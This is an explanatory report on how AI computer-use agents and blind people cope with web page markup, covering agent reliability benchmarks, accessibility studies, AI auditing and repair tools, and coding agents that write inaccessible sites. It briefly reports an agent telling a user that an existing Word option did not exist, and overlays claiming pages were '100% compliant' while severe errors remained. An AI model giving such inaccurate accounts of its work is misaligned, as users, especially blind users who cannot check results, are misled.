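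These results measure which option the agent chose, not whether it succeeded, since there was no correct laptop to click. They still matter for reliability because a user who asks for a good hotel would not want the answer to depend on the colour behind its name. An agent that read only the accessibility tree would receive the same text for the white and orange versions, so the colour couldn't affect its choice.

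Text colour had no consistent effect in the experiment, but all five colours tested were fairly dark or strong. The result therefore doesn't cover low-contrast text, the most common accessibility error. Low contrast is more likely to affect agents that rely on vision than agents that read the accessibility tree.

### Does the same agent succeed twice?

Agents can also fail a task they have completed before, even if nothing on the page has changed. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) repeated tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer. An agent running on GPT-5 completed about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but completed only about 36% in all ten.

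In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average success rate of 70% and completed 61% of tasks in all three attempts. If it had been equally likely to succeed at every task, it would have done so for only about 35% of them (0.70 × 0.70 × 0.70). Its failures were therefore concentrated in particular tasks, as the earlier discussion of long tasks suggested.

Cosmetic changes made Claude less reliable. The share of tasks it completed in all three attempts fell from 61% to 56% when two of the attempts ran on a computer that looked slightly different. GPT-5's share fell from 45% to 42%, which could be due to chance, and Kimi 2.5's hardly changed. Clearer instructions had a larger effect, raising GPT-5's share from 45% to 58%. Unclear instructions may therefore cause some failures that look like problems with the page.

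Guan and colleagues also repeated 278 of their tasks. Overall success rates differed by no more than 1.4 percentage points between the two runs, but the results for individual tasks were less stable. With plain screenshots, GPT-5 mini scored 52.5% both times, yet 17% of the tasks had a different outcome. All four models tested were more consistent with Browser Use than with plain screenshots. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, had the same outcome on 97.5% of tasks with Browser Use and 90.6% with plain screenshots. Part of this difference is expected, because an agent that nearly always succeeds has less room to vary.

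Because of this variation, if an agent succeeds on one version of a page and fails on another, a developer can't tell from a single attempt at each whether the markup made the difference.

### What the newest models can do

All the experiments in this section used models that are at least one generation old. The best models to attempt all of ComponentBench were GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted only the hard set, where it completed 65.4% of tasks from plain screenshots, slightly more than Gemini 3 Flash. Ullrich and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Three of the four agents that Yu and colleagues tested ran on small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

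Models have since become much better at operating computers. Epoch AI, a research group, describes OSWorld 2.0 as a set of 108 tasks on desktop and web applications that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The stricter of its two scores is the percentage of tasks an agent completes in full, and the partial score is the average share of a task's checkpoints that the agent passes.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model in the repeated-attempt tests, completed fewer than 10% of these tasks in full, according to scores compiled by Steel.dev. The larger and newer Claude Opus 5 completed 31%, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 completed 32%. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 42%, but Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading. Agents have also become faster. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

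The most recent scores come from version 2.1 of the benchmark. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives these partial scores for tasks that need no internet connection:

| Model | Partial score on OSWorld 2.1 |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 81.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.5% |

These scores can't be compared with scores on version 2.0, and an agent with a partial score of nearly 90% may complete fewer than nine tasks in ten. On version 2.0, Muse Spark passed 67% of the checkpoints but completed only 32% of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra is no longer OpenAI's latest model, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists computer use among the improvements in its successors.

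OSWorld scores combine vision with planning, memory and many other skills, and they don't compare the same model with and without the accessibility tree. ScreenSpot-Pro measures vision more directly. In ComponentBench, agents on cluttered pages failed mostly by choosing the wrong target, so a model that points more accurately should fail less often there. GPT-6 Astra would therefore probably need the tree on fewer pages than GPT-5.4 did, but measuring how many fewer would require rerunning the ComponentBench comparison.

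### Where agents still depend on markup

Even with better vision, some agents will still depend on good markup for some pages. A strong model can already use many simple pages from screenshots alone, even if their markup is poor, but only if the agent's developer provides screenshots. Playwright's tool sends the accessibility tree by default. With only the tree, a better model will have just as much trouble identifying an unnamed button, unless it requests a screenshot.

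Agents that receive both the accessibility tree and a screenshot are harder to predict. An unnamed button gives the agent a reason to check the screenshot, but a false name that matches the user's request does not. ComponentBench can't show how often false names mislead these agents, because its trees and screenshots generally agree. Testing that would require pages where the two conflict, as with the misleadingly labeled save and cancel buttons in Merj's experiment.

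On some pages, a good accessibility tree will still help even an agent with excellent vision. A screenshot shows only part of a long page, while the tree can include sections further down and details that the design shows only faintly or not at all, such as whether a field is required. An agent without the tree can often find these by scrolling and clicking, but each extra step takes time and adds a chance of error.

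## Does a page that works for disabled people also work for agents?

Advice to website owners often treats screen-reader users and agents as a single audience. a13i's *The Convergence*, a page from a project that promotes markup for both groups, argues that they depend on markup that describes the page accurately. Search Engine Journal's *The Accessibility Tree Is How AI Agents Read Your Site* (2026) calls them "different audiences with identical broken structure". *The Web Is Being Made Accessible for AI, Not People*, which criticizes sites that accommodate agents before disabled people, describes a narrower overlap.

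Disabled people and agents certainly have some needs in common, because neither a screen reader nor an agent that reads the accessibility tree can identify a button that has no name. But A11y-CUA, the study people most often cite as evidence of this overlap, did not measure it.

### What A11y-CUA tested

Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026) recorded 40.4 hours of 16 people doing 60 everyday tasks on Windows computers. They presented the results in *A11y-CUA Dataset* at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. Eight participants were sighted, and the other eight, who were blind or had low vision, used screen readers. One task was to find a 10-inch frying pan on Walmart's website and add it to the cart. Others involved changing system settings, editing documents, playing media or moving work between applications.

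The researchers then gave the same tasks to an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, under three conditions. By default, the agent had a mouse, a keyboard and screenshots of the whole screen, and it completed 78.3% of the tasks. In the second condition, it received the same screenshots but could only use the keyboard, and it completed 41.7%. In the third, it could use the mouse again, but the researchers magnified the display to 150%, so each screenshot showed only part of the desktop, and it completed 28.3%. The agent did worse in both restricted conditions even though it could take up to 100 steps in them, compared with 50 by default.

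The researchers restricted the agent but didn't change the websites or applications, so the results show how much this agent relied on a mouse and a full view of the screen. They can't show how a missing label affects the agent, because the researchers didn't add or remove any labels.

In the keyboard-only condition, the agent was more like a sighted person who can't use a mouse than a screen reader user. The screen reader NVDA was running, but the agent received neither its speech nor the accessibility tree. Inaccessible software can't explain most of the agent's failures, because the blind and low-vision participants completed 84.6% of the same tasks using only a keyboard.

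Some accounts get the experiment wrong. a13i reports that the researchers compared accessible pages with pages that had barriers, and that success fell by half or more on the latter. It also gives the wrong title for the paper. *Accessibility Is Business-Critical in the Age of AI Agents*, a post on a software vendor's blog, lists the three conditions correctly but uses the keyboard-only result to argue that missing roles and poor labels make agents stall. The post argues that agents that read the accessibility tree rely on the same information as keyboard users, but the agent in the experiment didn't read the tree.

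Gao's Magento test is better evidence that faulty markup can halve an agent's success rate, because it did change the pages.

### Scores that don't add up

The A11y-CUA paper also gives conflicting scores for the agent. The table below converts the agent's percentages into tasks completed, and shows both scores where the paper gives two for the same group of tasks.

| Tasks | Blind and low-vision participants | Agent, default | Agent, keyboard only |
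|---|---|---|---|
| System settings and files | 93.8% | 12 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Web browsing | 92.7% | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Document editing | 87.5% | 8 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Media | 83.3% | 8 or 10 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Workflows across applications | 65.6% | 7 or 4 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| All | 84.6% | 47 of 60 (78.3%) | 25 of 60 (41.7%) |

The main passage on success rates reports that the default agent completed 8 media tasks and 7 workflow tasks, and 45 tasks overall (75%). A later passage reports 10 media tasks and 4 workflow tasks, and 44 overall (73%). The headline figure of 47 successes requires 10 media tasks and 7 workflow tasks, so each passage probably contains one wrong score. The drop to 25 tasks with the keyboard alone is large whichever total is right.

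The magnifier result is less certain. The paper's summary table gives 28.3%, which is 17 tasks, but the text says the agent completed only two.

The evidence for websites in particular is limited. The agent completed 10 of the 12 browsing tasks by default and 6 with the keyboard alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

### How the blind participants worked

On average, the blind and low-vision participants took 211 seconds per task, compared with 92 for the sighted participants. The blind and low-vision participants never used the mouse and pressed about 179 keys per task. Of those presses, 72% were arrow keys or Tab, which move between items on the screen. They often had to wait for the screen reader to finish speaking before they knew where they were. Switching to another application could move the keyboard focus, and then they had to find their place again.

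They also checked their work more than the sighted participants did. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues describe how they verified before committing, listening for a confirmation such as "Saved" or "Added to cart" and sometimes repeating an action to be sure it had worked. This took time but prevented mistakes. In all three conditions, by contrast, the agent often completed every step except the last. For example, it chose to export a document as a PDF but never clicked "Save".

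When something went wrong, the participants usually corrected the last step and carried on, while the keyboard-only agent tended to repeat a long series of steps or start again.

Some participants moved through the screen item by item, some jumped with keyboard shortcuts, and others used menus and system commands. On the frying-pan task, one participant searched the page and took 237 seconds and 64 actions, while another moved in small steps and took only 77 seconds, despite using 77 actions. A page that suits one screen-reader user may therefore be slow for another.

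None of the eight blind and low-vision participants managed to record a selected area of the screen, which the sighted participants did by dragging the mouse. It could also be done with keyboard shortcuts, but these eight didn't know them. They were also working remotely on the researchers' laptops, where two of them found that their custom shortcuts didn't work, so they might have been faster on their own computers.

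### How often barriers delay or stop people

The American Foundation for the Blind has used a diary study and a larger survey to try to measure how often people run into barriers on ordinary websites. A laboratory study can't show this if its tasks were chosen because they can be completed.

For the diary study in *Barriers to Digital Inclusion 2*, Silverman, Abdolrahmani and colleagues (2024) asked 20 blind and low-vision Americans to record their digital activities for ten days in late 2023. The participants met a barrier in about 21% of 1,608 activities. The rate was 12% for email and other communications, 27% for online shopping and 44% for kiosks, such as check-in screens.

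On tasks with a barrier, participants spent 55% of their time dealing with the barrier, so a task that should take 45 minutes took 100. One woman couldn't use the city and date fields on an airline's website and spent three hours booking the flight by phone.

They described 227 of the barriers in detail, with these outcomes:

| What happened | Share of barriers |
|---|---|
| Solved or worked around it alone | 47% |
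| Got unpaid help from a sighted person | 23% |
| Gave up on the task | 20% |
| Reached the goal another way, such as by phone | 7% |
| Paid a visual interpreter | 3% |

If these barriers are typical of the rest, people abandoned about 4% of all their digital activities because of a barrier (20% of 21%). With only 20 participants, that is a rough estimate.

Unlabelled buttons and links came up 35 times. Someone buying a bus ticket found that the buttons for choosing a return trip and adding it to the cart had no names. They had to "randomly select the buttons to see what happens", going back a page after each wrong guess. An agent in the T-shirt shop with only the accessibility tree would have to guess too. But 27 other descriptions were about poor contrast, layout, colours or font sizes, which mostly affect people with low vision.

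The results of the earlier, larger survey were similar. In the American Foundation for the Blind's *Access Barriers in Websites and Mobile Apps*, 21% of respondents met barriers on websites at least once a day, and 27% met them less than once a month. Of those who shopped on websites, 28% had trouble at least half the time. Asked for their most frequent problems on websites, 298 respondents mentioned unlabelled items and 52 mentioned poor contrast.

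The damage doesn't depend much on how many faults a site has. One respondent said of mobile apps that "it's often just one small feature that stops the entire process", such as the button that places an order. The same is true of agents, as the earlier calculation showed for a 20-step task with one unreliable step.

### What happens when a blind person uses an agent

An agent might get a blind person past a barrier that their screen reader can't handle. In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in everyday computer use. Eight blind people used an agent called OLLA on their own computers for three weeks. OLLA accepts typed or dictated requests in ordinary language and reports each action in sound. The participants gave it 1,258 commands in 12 Windows desktop applications, such as Word, Excel and Zoom.

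During the study, OLLA ran on GPT-5, which received a screenshot and the Windows counterpart of the accessibility tree at every step. It completed 52.5% of the commands and partly completed another 34.3%, finishing about two thirds of the necessary steps on average in those cases. The researchers later ran the same commands with four other models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest at 48.5%, and the difference could be due to chance.

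They also examined GPT-5's 597 unsuccessful attempts. The shares below can overlap, because an attempt could have more than one problem.

| Type of failure | Share of unsuccessful attempts |
|---|---|
| Tried to use a control that didn't exist or wasn't where the agent expected | 24.6% |
| Didn't find an option behind a menu or dialog | 21.4% |
| Followed a familiar procedure that didn't fit the application | 17.1% |
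| Chose a common default instead of what the user had asked for | 11.4% |
| Lost track of what had been open or active earlier | 10.2% |
| Couldn't carry work from one application to another | 7.4% |
| Built a formula or other structured request incorrectly | 5.9% |

The second type is especially relevant to page design. GPT-5 could set a Word document's margins to "Narrow", which appears as soon as the margins menu opens. It often failed to set custom margins, because that required opening another dialog and filling in several fields. In one case it told the user that the option didn't exist.

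Among the attempts that GPT-5 partly completed, 20.6% failed because it dropped one of the user's requirements. When asked for Arial at size 14, for instance, it might change the font but not the size. In 17.6%, it didn't stop when it should have. After creating a new Excel sheet, it sometimes kept pressing the same control and added more sheets.

The study shows that an agent can have a structured description of the interface and still choose a control that the description doesn't include, but it didn't cover websites or compare good markup with bad. The participants also chose which tasks to attempt. Some avoided tasks involving banking or passwords, and some stopped giving the agent certain kinds of work after it failed at them, so 52.5% may not be the rate for everything they wanted to delegate. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and the newest models would very probably do better.

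Many participants wanted help rather than full automation. They asked for an agent that could explain an unfamiliar menu, say what had changed after a click, and check with them before doing anything important. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues heard similar requests, including for an easy way to undo the agent's actions.

### What people and agents need from a page

The next table brings these findings together with the mechanisms and experiments in earlier sections.

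| Property of the page | Why it matters to people | Why it matters to agents |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate names, roles and states | Screen readers announce them, and people who control a computer by voice say the names | Agents that read the tree use them to choose a control and check the result |
| Marked-up headings and regions | Screen-reader users jump between them | They help an agent find the right part of a long page |
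| Text alternatives for images | Blind people depend on them | Agents that receive only text depend on them |
| Good contrast | People with low vision need it to read | It may help agents that work from screenshots |
| Captions | Deaf people need them to follow a video | They help only when the task depends on speech that the agent can't hear |
| Keyboard operation | Screen-reader users and people who can't use a mouse depend on it | Most agents can click instead |
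| Plain language | It helps many people, especially some with cognitive disabilities | Models cope with difficult text, but not always with ambiguous text |
| Choices visible without opening a menu | They save time and searching | Agents often miss hidden choices |
| Confirmation that stays on the page | People can check it later | An agent may not observe the page while a brief message is showing |
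| Compact markup | It makes little direct difference | It reduces the amount of text the model has to process |

The needs of disabled people and agents overlap most in the first three rows, at least for agents that receive the accessibility tree. An agent that works from plain screenshots needs nothing in those rows directly.

Low contrast, the most common error in WebAIM's audits, doesn't affect an agent that reads text. A shop could therefore fix more than half of its detected errors without changing what the agent receives. Low contrast may still affect agents that rely on vision, as UI-TARS's trouble with a dark theme suggested.

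Captions rarely matter when an agent is booking a flight or buying a T-shirt. They matter when a user asks it to follow a video tutorial and it receives only occasional screenshots. Even then, a written transcript on the page is more useful because it contains all the spoken words, and a screenshot shows only the caption line on screen at that moment.

A page can work for an agent but exclude a person who uses only a keyboard. If a developer builds the T-shirt shop's "Add to cart" button from a `div` with `role="button"` and no keyboard support, an agent can still click it by its reference, but that person can't order. The fault would affect an agent only if the agent had to use the keyboard, as in the A11y-CUA experiment.

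It is harder to say whether plain language helps both disabled people and agents. Grenier, in a March 2026 post to a W3C mailing list, counts it as useful to both. But a model can usually follow a returns policy written in legal English that many customers can't. Simple words can also be vague, like the menu label "More" in the earlier example of a hidden setting.

A page can also work for disabled people but not for agents. Some accessible menus add their options to the DOM only when opened. A screen-reader user presses a key and hears the first option, but an agent has to open the menu, read the page again and choose an option before the menu closes. This may partly explain why React Aria scored below plain HTML in Gao's experiment.

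A blind customer can hear a brief confirmation message that an agent misses. With ARIA, a developer can mark a message such as "Added to cart" so that a screen reader announces it as soon as it appears.

People also benefit from visible choices and messages that stay on screen. One sighted participant in A11y-CUA couldn't find PowerPoint's setting for turning a slide upright because it was three levels down in a menu. But people have better ways to recover than agents do, and accessibility rules don't require every option to be visible.

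### Are agents a kind of screen-reader user?

The comparison between disabled people and agents works for an agent that receives only the accessibility tree and has to find a control by its name. It soon fails in other cases.

The most obvious difference is vision. Many agents receive a screenshot as well as the accessibility tree, or instead of it, so they can look at a button that has no name. A blind person has to guess what the button does or ask someone. In the diary study, sighted helpers spent an average of 12 minutes on each barrier, and some participants had to say their date of birth or banking PIN aloud to get help. An agent that works from screenshots is more like a sighted mouse user. In some respects it also resembles a person with low vision, since both have trouble with small targets and crowded layouts.

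Agents and screen-reader users are slow for different reasons. A hundred links before the main content are a serious nuisance for someone who has to listen to them, but an agent receives the text of all hundred at once. Even so, the default agent in A11y-CUA averaged 325 seconds per task, longer than the blind and low-vision participants, and the keyboard-only agent took 651, though newer agents are faster.

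People also remember how a site works. Someone who buys groceries from the same shop every week learns where its unlabelled checkout button is. The blind and low-vision participants also had long experience with screen readers, averaging 14 years. An agent may start without any record of its last visit unless its developer has provided one. It has general knowledge of popular software, but this can mislead it. In OneNote, for example, GPT-5 looked for commands where Word has them. Within a task, an agent can hold far more of a page's text than anyone could remember from hearing it once, but it can still lose track of an instruction, such as the user's request for size 14.

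Repetition tires people. Participants in the diary study reported frustration, anger or anxiety in 66 of the 227 barrier descriptions. An agent can try every button on a page without getting tired, which helps when the buttons are harmless. But a person who presses "New sheet" and hears a new sheet announced has little reason to press it again, while the agent working in Excel kept adding sheets. A developer therefore has to limit the agent's attempts.

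The consequences of an error always fall on people, not on the agent. If an agent orders a shirt in the wrong size, the customer has to return it.

Hu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this matters most when the customer is blind. They collected 778 examples of assistance for blind and low-vision people from 417 publications, 100 of them about using websites, documents and other digital interfaces. They say that designers of agents usually assume a user can glance at the result and easily correct it. A blind user often can't, so a mistake that the agent presents confidently may go unnoticed. Hu and colleagues want agents for blind people to report uncertainty, and to pause or decline to act when a mistake would be serious.

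They also reject the idea that more capable models alone will solve the problem. Their evidence is limited, because the 778 examples show what researchers have worked on rather than how often agents harm blind users, and most concern reading, objects or moving around in the physical world. A better model will surely make fewer mistakes, but a blind person will find the remaining ones no easier to detect, and may be less likely to suspect them if the agent is nearly always right.

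A blind customer who uses an agent to shop still needs an accessible cart page. If the agent mistakenly types a "2" into the field for printed text, a sighted customer can see the mistake in the order summary before paying. A blind customer can catch it only if the summary works with a screen reader or the agent reports it.

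## Can AI tools find, repair and avoid accessibility errors?

An agent that can't buy a T-shirt because the "Add to cart" button has no name has, in effect, found an accessibility error. Site owners could have agents shop on their sites and investigate each failure as a possible accessibility error. This would test the open menus and half-completed forms that ordinary audits miss. A failed purchase doesn't prove that the page is at fault, because agents also fail on well-built pages, sometimes at tasks they have completed before.

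### Telling page faults from agent mistakes

*A11yLTLNav* shows that an automated checker can easily mistake an agent's errors for accessibility faults in the page. In its experiment, an agent attempted tasks on 31 websites using only the keyboard and a screen reader's output, and a language model then read the records and listed the accessibility faults. Reviewers confirmed only 158 of the 276 reported faults (57%). The agent ran out of steps in 59% of its attempts, and 71% contained at least one failed action.

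One false report involved a size menu set to "All sizes". The screen reader also announced the available options, including XS. The agent pressed the down arrow, which changed the selection to XS. The model mistook the earlier "XS" for the old selection and reported that the menu hadn't responded.

The checker that the researchers built separates exploring a page from judging it. One part presses keys at random, choosing from those that suit the current control, such as arrow keys in a menu. Another part compares the page before and after each key press against fixed rules, without a language model. One of the rules reads:

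```
G(openModal(d) → X focusInside(d))
```

G means "at every point" and X means "in the next state", so whenever a key press opens a dialog d, the keyboard focus must move inside d. If the focus stays on the button behind the dialog, the checker reports a fault. The part that explores the page has no task to complete, so aimless key presses don't count against the page.

Reviewers confirmed that 274 of the 309 errors this checker reported were real, a precision of 88.7%. The checker took about half an hour per site, compared with more than nine hours for the agent.

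Recall, the share of real errors that a checker reports, is harder to measure here because nobody listed all the faults on the 31 sites. Three half-hour runs together found 424 confirmed faults, and the first run alone found at most 65% of them. Fixed rules also can't determine whether an image's description contains what a shopper needs to know.

### Giving the model better evidence

Checking accessibility criteria that depend on meaning requires a language model, and the model judges better when other programs collect the evidence. *InterA11y* (Zhong, Mallavarapu and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that works this way for ten WCAG criteria. Written instructions specify the evidence each criterion requires, and 46 small tools gather it. For example, one tool shows a chart in shades of grey so that the model can check whether the chart's meaning depends on colour. Others press keys,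 fill in forms or record what a screen reader would announce.

The researchers tested the checker on 197 elements from saved copies of 54 real pages. Accessibility experts had found an error in 107 of those elements. The table compares the checker with two general-purpose web agents that received the same instructions.

| Checker | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| InterA11y | 93.1% | 79.0% |
| Browser Use | 75.6% | 36.0% |
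| Browser Use with InterA11y's tools | 83.4% | 42.3% |
| AgentLab | 77.3% | 22.2% |
| AgentLab with InterA11y's tools | 88.3% | 44.9% |

The best earlier checker based on a language model had a recall of 44.4%. The paper's introduction gives a precision of 95.7% for rule-based checkers and about 77% for the general agents. Its detailed results give a precision of 97.6% for axe-core and 90.3% for the best combination of rules from eleven checkers. InterA11y's error reports are therefore about as reliable as those of rule-based checkers, and it finds many more of these errors.

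It found nearly all the errors in image descriptions and link names, but only 53% of those involving the keyboard and focus, and half of those involving cues and feedback. The last group includes the vanishing "Added to cart" message.

Mishra, Karthik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing*, accepted more false alarms in exchange for higher recall. They assigned a separate agent to each of 40 WCAG criteria and compared the findings with expert audits of 11 scholarly websites. The agents found 67 of the 78 problems in the experts' reports (86%), while axe-core found 36%. The agents' precision was lower, at 56% compared with 90% for axe-core. Their true precision may be higher, because Mishra and colleagues counted a finding as false if the experts' report didn't mention it, and the experts may have missed some problems or left them out.

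Agents report far fewer accessibility faults when they have to decide for themselves where to look. In *Can Browser Agents Detect Accessibility Issues?*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) set 686 tasks for agents running on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, using copies of an online shop, its administration pages, GitLab and a Reddit-style forum. When a task named the control and what to check, such as whether the keyboard can reach GitLab's "Collapse sidebar" button, the agents reported the fault in 45% to 93% of attempts, depending on the model and the type of check. When it named only a broad category, such as "Keyboard", they reported it in 2% to 43%.

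The agents mainly failed to gather the right evidence and to connect it to the right control. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a record of which controls the Tab key had reached, its recall on keyboard navigation rose from 10% to 67% and its precision from 47% to 88%. Doubling the number of steps did not consistently improve results. Adding W3C's explanation of the keyboard criterion lowered GPT-5.5's success rate from 94% to 73% on tasks that named the control and the check.

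These models are no longer the best available, but Zhong and colleagues saw a similar effect with newer, mostly small ones. On their own test cases, letting the model use the tools reduced the share of false reports from 27% to 9%. So a developer who wants to audit a shop with an agent should have ordinary software press the keys and record what happens, and use the model to interpret the results.

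### Repairs that leave errors behind

Once a checker has found an error, a model can often write a repair for a cent or two. *LLM Based Web Accessibility Repair* (Oyelayo, Abushaqra and colleagues, 2026) tested the quality of such repairs by Kimi K2.5. It also tested detection on 662 pages, half of which the researchers had corrected. The model had 50% precision and 94% recall, almost the same as axe-core's 51% and 93%. Neither tool's result is impressive, since a program that flagged every page would have had 50% precision and 100% recall. Some of the corrected pages may still have contained errors, which would make both tools look worse than they were.

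The model tried to repair 308 files under two conditions, one allowing a single attempt per file and the other allowing up to three attempts with feedback on what had failed.

| Result | Single attempt | Up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Files with fewer violations | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Files with no violations left | 25.7% | 23.7% |
| Files with their structure preserved | 68.2% | 69.5% |
| Average violations left, from 3.98 | 1.68 | 1.71 |
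| Model cost per file | $0.016 | $0.024 |

The retries raised the cost by about half and improved nothing. In 31% of files, the model used all three attempts and still failed the researchers' checks.

A repair can change a page's structure without damaging the page. The most frequent violation in the sample was content outside any landmark, and the usual repair wraps that content in a new element. But the checks covered the page's structure rather than its behaviour, so some of these changes may have broken a menu or a form unnoticed.

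Some repairs also introduced ARIA errors. For example, the model put `aria-hidden="true"` on dialogs whose buttons users could still reach with the keyboard. This can remove the buttons from the accessibility tree, which is worse for an agent that reads the tree than buttons without names.

### Harm to pages that were already accessible

A repair tool that runs on every page will also alter good ones. In *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair*, Wanscher, Lorensen and colleagues (2026) measured the damage with a browser extension that asks a small model on the user's computer to improve a page's styling. They tested it on ten sites with clear violations, such as Temu and Ryanair, and ten with good reputations for accessibility, including GOV.UK, Wikipedia and WebAIM. One evaluator scored each page before and after the changes on 18 criteria, such as contrast, font size and button spacing.

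Five of the six models produced usable styling. On the accessible sites, they improved the page in 14 of 50 trials and made it worse in 14. On the faulty sites, they improved it in 10 and made it worse in 6. There were too few trials to tell whether the extension does more good than harm on either group of sites, but the results give no reason to run it unsupervised.

The models mostly succeeded with changes that suit a whole page, such as larger text. They often got contrast wrong because they received a shortened list of style rules and no picture of the result, so they couldn't tell which text would end up on which background. The models were small (7 to 14 billion parameters), and larger ones that can view the page would probably do better. Such styling changes seldom affect names or roles, so they would do little for an agent that reads the accessibility tree.

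Wanscher and colleagues then built a safeguard that applies a change, audits the page again, and keeps the change only if the number of violations falls and no new type appears. In a test, it rejected all 126 harmful changes made by a program designed to produce bad styling, but the researchers had yet to run it with real models. It also can't stop harm that its audit doesn't detect, such as a wrong name on a button.

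Many site owners already use overlays, which are scripts that try to repair a page automatically after it loads. For *Future Imperfect?*, Hartman and Gorichanaz (2026) built two websites with deliberate WCAG violations and tried three AI-powered overlays on each. The overlays fixed some simpler errors, such as missing image descriptions and form labels, but many severe errors remained, even when an overlay reported that the page was "100% compliant".

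An earlier study by the same researchers, *Evaluating AI-Powered Website Accessibility Overlays*, helps explain why an owner might believe that report. Automated tests showed an improvement, but manual tests with a keyboard and screen reader still found major errors. The added labels could help an agent that reads the page after the overlay has run, but they won't help it use a button whose script is broken.

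### What coding agents write by default

Repair would matter less if AI tools wrote accessible pages to begin with. Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, had coding agents build 90 websites from plain descriptions that didn't ask for accessibility. The agents built 30 versions each of a course catalogue, a meal planner and a travel journal with charts. The agents were Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, running on four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.

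The researchers clicked through each site with a script and audited it at several points with three checkers. All 90 sites had accessibility errors, including the 80 that passed every functional test. The number of faulty elements per site ranged from 2 to 425 and averaged 80. WebAIM's average of 56 errors isn't directly comparable, because it covers only home pages.

Every site had low-contrast text, which accounted for about three quarters of the faulty elements. Errors that affect agents more directly were also common. In 27 of the 30 meal planners, form fields lacked reliable names or labels. On 36 of the 90 sites, at least one control had an accessible name that didn't match its visible text. In one catalogue, a button read "EpochHistory, in context" but had the accessible name "Go to course catalog".

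The coding agents apparently knew something about accessibility but didn't act on it. The agents mentioned accessibility in 39 of the 81 runs where the researchers could read their reasoning, but no run included an accessibility check. Scores differed significantly between models, with Claude Sonnet 5 highest and GPT-5.6 Sol lowest, but more reasoning effort made no significant difference.

Three blind testers then tried one site of each kind. They reported 10, 7 and 5 problems on the meal planner, and 2, 2 and 3 on the travel journal. But the automated audit had found more faulty elements on the journal (25) than on the planner (15). Three testers are too few to show how well audits predict human difficulty, but *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility*, a research review by Aljedaani and Mollik (2026), found that evaluations often don't involve disabled people directly.

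### What happens when the agent gets accessibility instructions

Huq and colleagues repeated 24 of the builds twice with extra instruction files, which they adapted from popular ones on GitHub. One file covered accessibility in general, and the other covered only contrast and included scripts for measuring it.

| Measure | No instructions | General instructions | Contrast instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
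| Accessibility score out of 100 | 88.1 | 92.1 | 92.6 |
| Elements with low contrast | 12.5% | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| Feature tests passed | 97.4% | 78.4% | 94.3% |

Both files helped, but every site still had errors. With the general instructions, the number of problems reported by the blind testers fell only from 38 to 32. Fewer features also worked with those instructions. On the meal planners, the share of feature tests passed fell from 93% to 63%. For an agent, and for most people, a button that doesn't work is a bigger problem than one with low-contrast text.

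Some agents also made accessible names less accurate while trying to improve them, by writing longer ARIA labels that no longer contained the words on the screen. Longer labels can give screen-reader users more context, but someone who controls the computer by voice may say the visible words and get no response. An agent that has to match a name in the accessibility tree with a button in a screenshot could also make mistakes.

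Builds with the contrast file scored higher on features, perhaps because the file gave the agent a narrow job and a way to measure success. Agents ran accessibility checks in 19 of the 24 builds with that file, compared with 11 of 24 with the general one. But each build ran only once per condition, and repeated builds varied by about 7 points on both scores, so the small differences between the two files may be due to chance.

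AudioEye tested a different situation, in which the customer asks for accessibility in the brief. According to KESQ's *Study* (2026), the company asked five coding tools, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Lovable, to build a news site, an online store and a financial services site that met WCAG. It concluded that the tools didn't meet basic accessibility standards. AudioEye sells repairs, and a single piece of pale text is enough to fail WCAG, so the verdict alone doesn't show how bad the sites were. Still, it is consistent with the academic study's finding that asking for accessibility isn't enough to get it.

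### Did AI-assisted coding cause the 2026 reversal?

WebAIM, as quoted by Agiledrop, suggested that greater reliance on third-party code and "automated or AI-assisted coding practices" contributed to the rise in errors in 2026. Some evidence fits this explanation. Low-contrast text made up nearly all of the rise and was the only error that coding agents made on every site in the 90-site study. ARIA use also rose by 27% in a year, and Huq and colleagues cite research in which models asked for accessible code added more ARIA and more ARIA errors.

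But low contrast was the most common error before coding agents existed, so you can't tell from it who wrote a page. ARIA is also unlikely to be the main cause of the rise. The average was no worse than in 2024, when far fewer developers used coding agents. Pages grew faster than errors over the year, so size alone could explain the increase, whoever wrote the code. Huq and colleagues also note earlier studies in which models wrote slightly more accessible code than people did.

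The average rose by about five errors per page. If developers had used AI to rebuild a tenth of the million home pages, each rebuilt page would need an average of about 50 more errors than the page it replaced to account for the whole increase. If they had rebuilt half, each would need about ten more. WebAIM's audit doesn't show how many pages were rebuilt with AI, because it examines finished pages and not how developers made them. AI-assisted coding may well have contributed, but the only evidence so far is that its use and the number of errors rose at the same time.

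### Is repair or faulty production likelier to win?

Over the next year or two, AI tools will probably add accessibility errors faster than they remove them. Coding agents add errors without being asked to, but a repair happens only if someone runs the tool, checks the result and publishes it. The model's fee is hardly an obstacle, since one attempt at each of a million files of similar size would cost about $16,000 at the price in the repair study. The larger expense is testing whether repaired pages, such as checkouts, still work.

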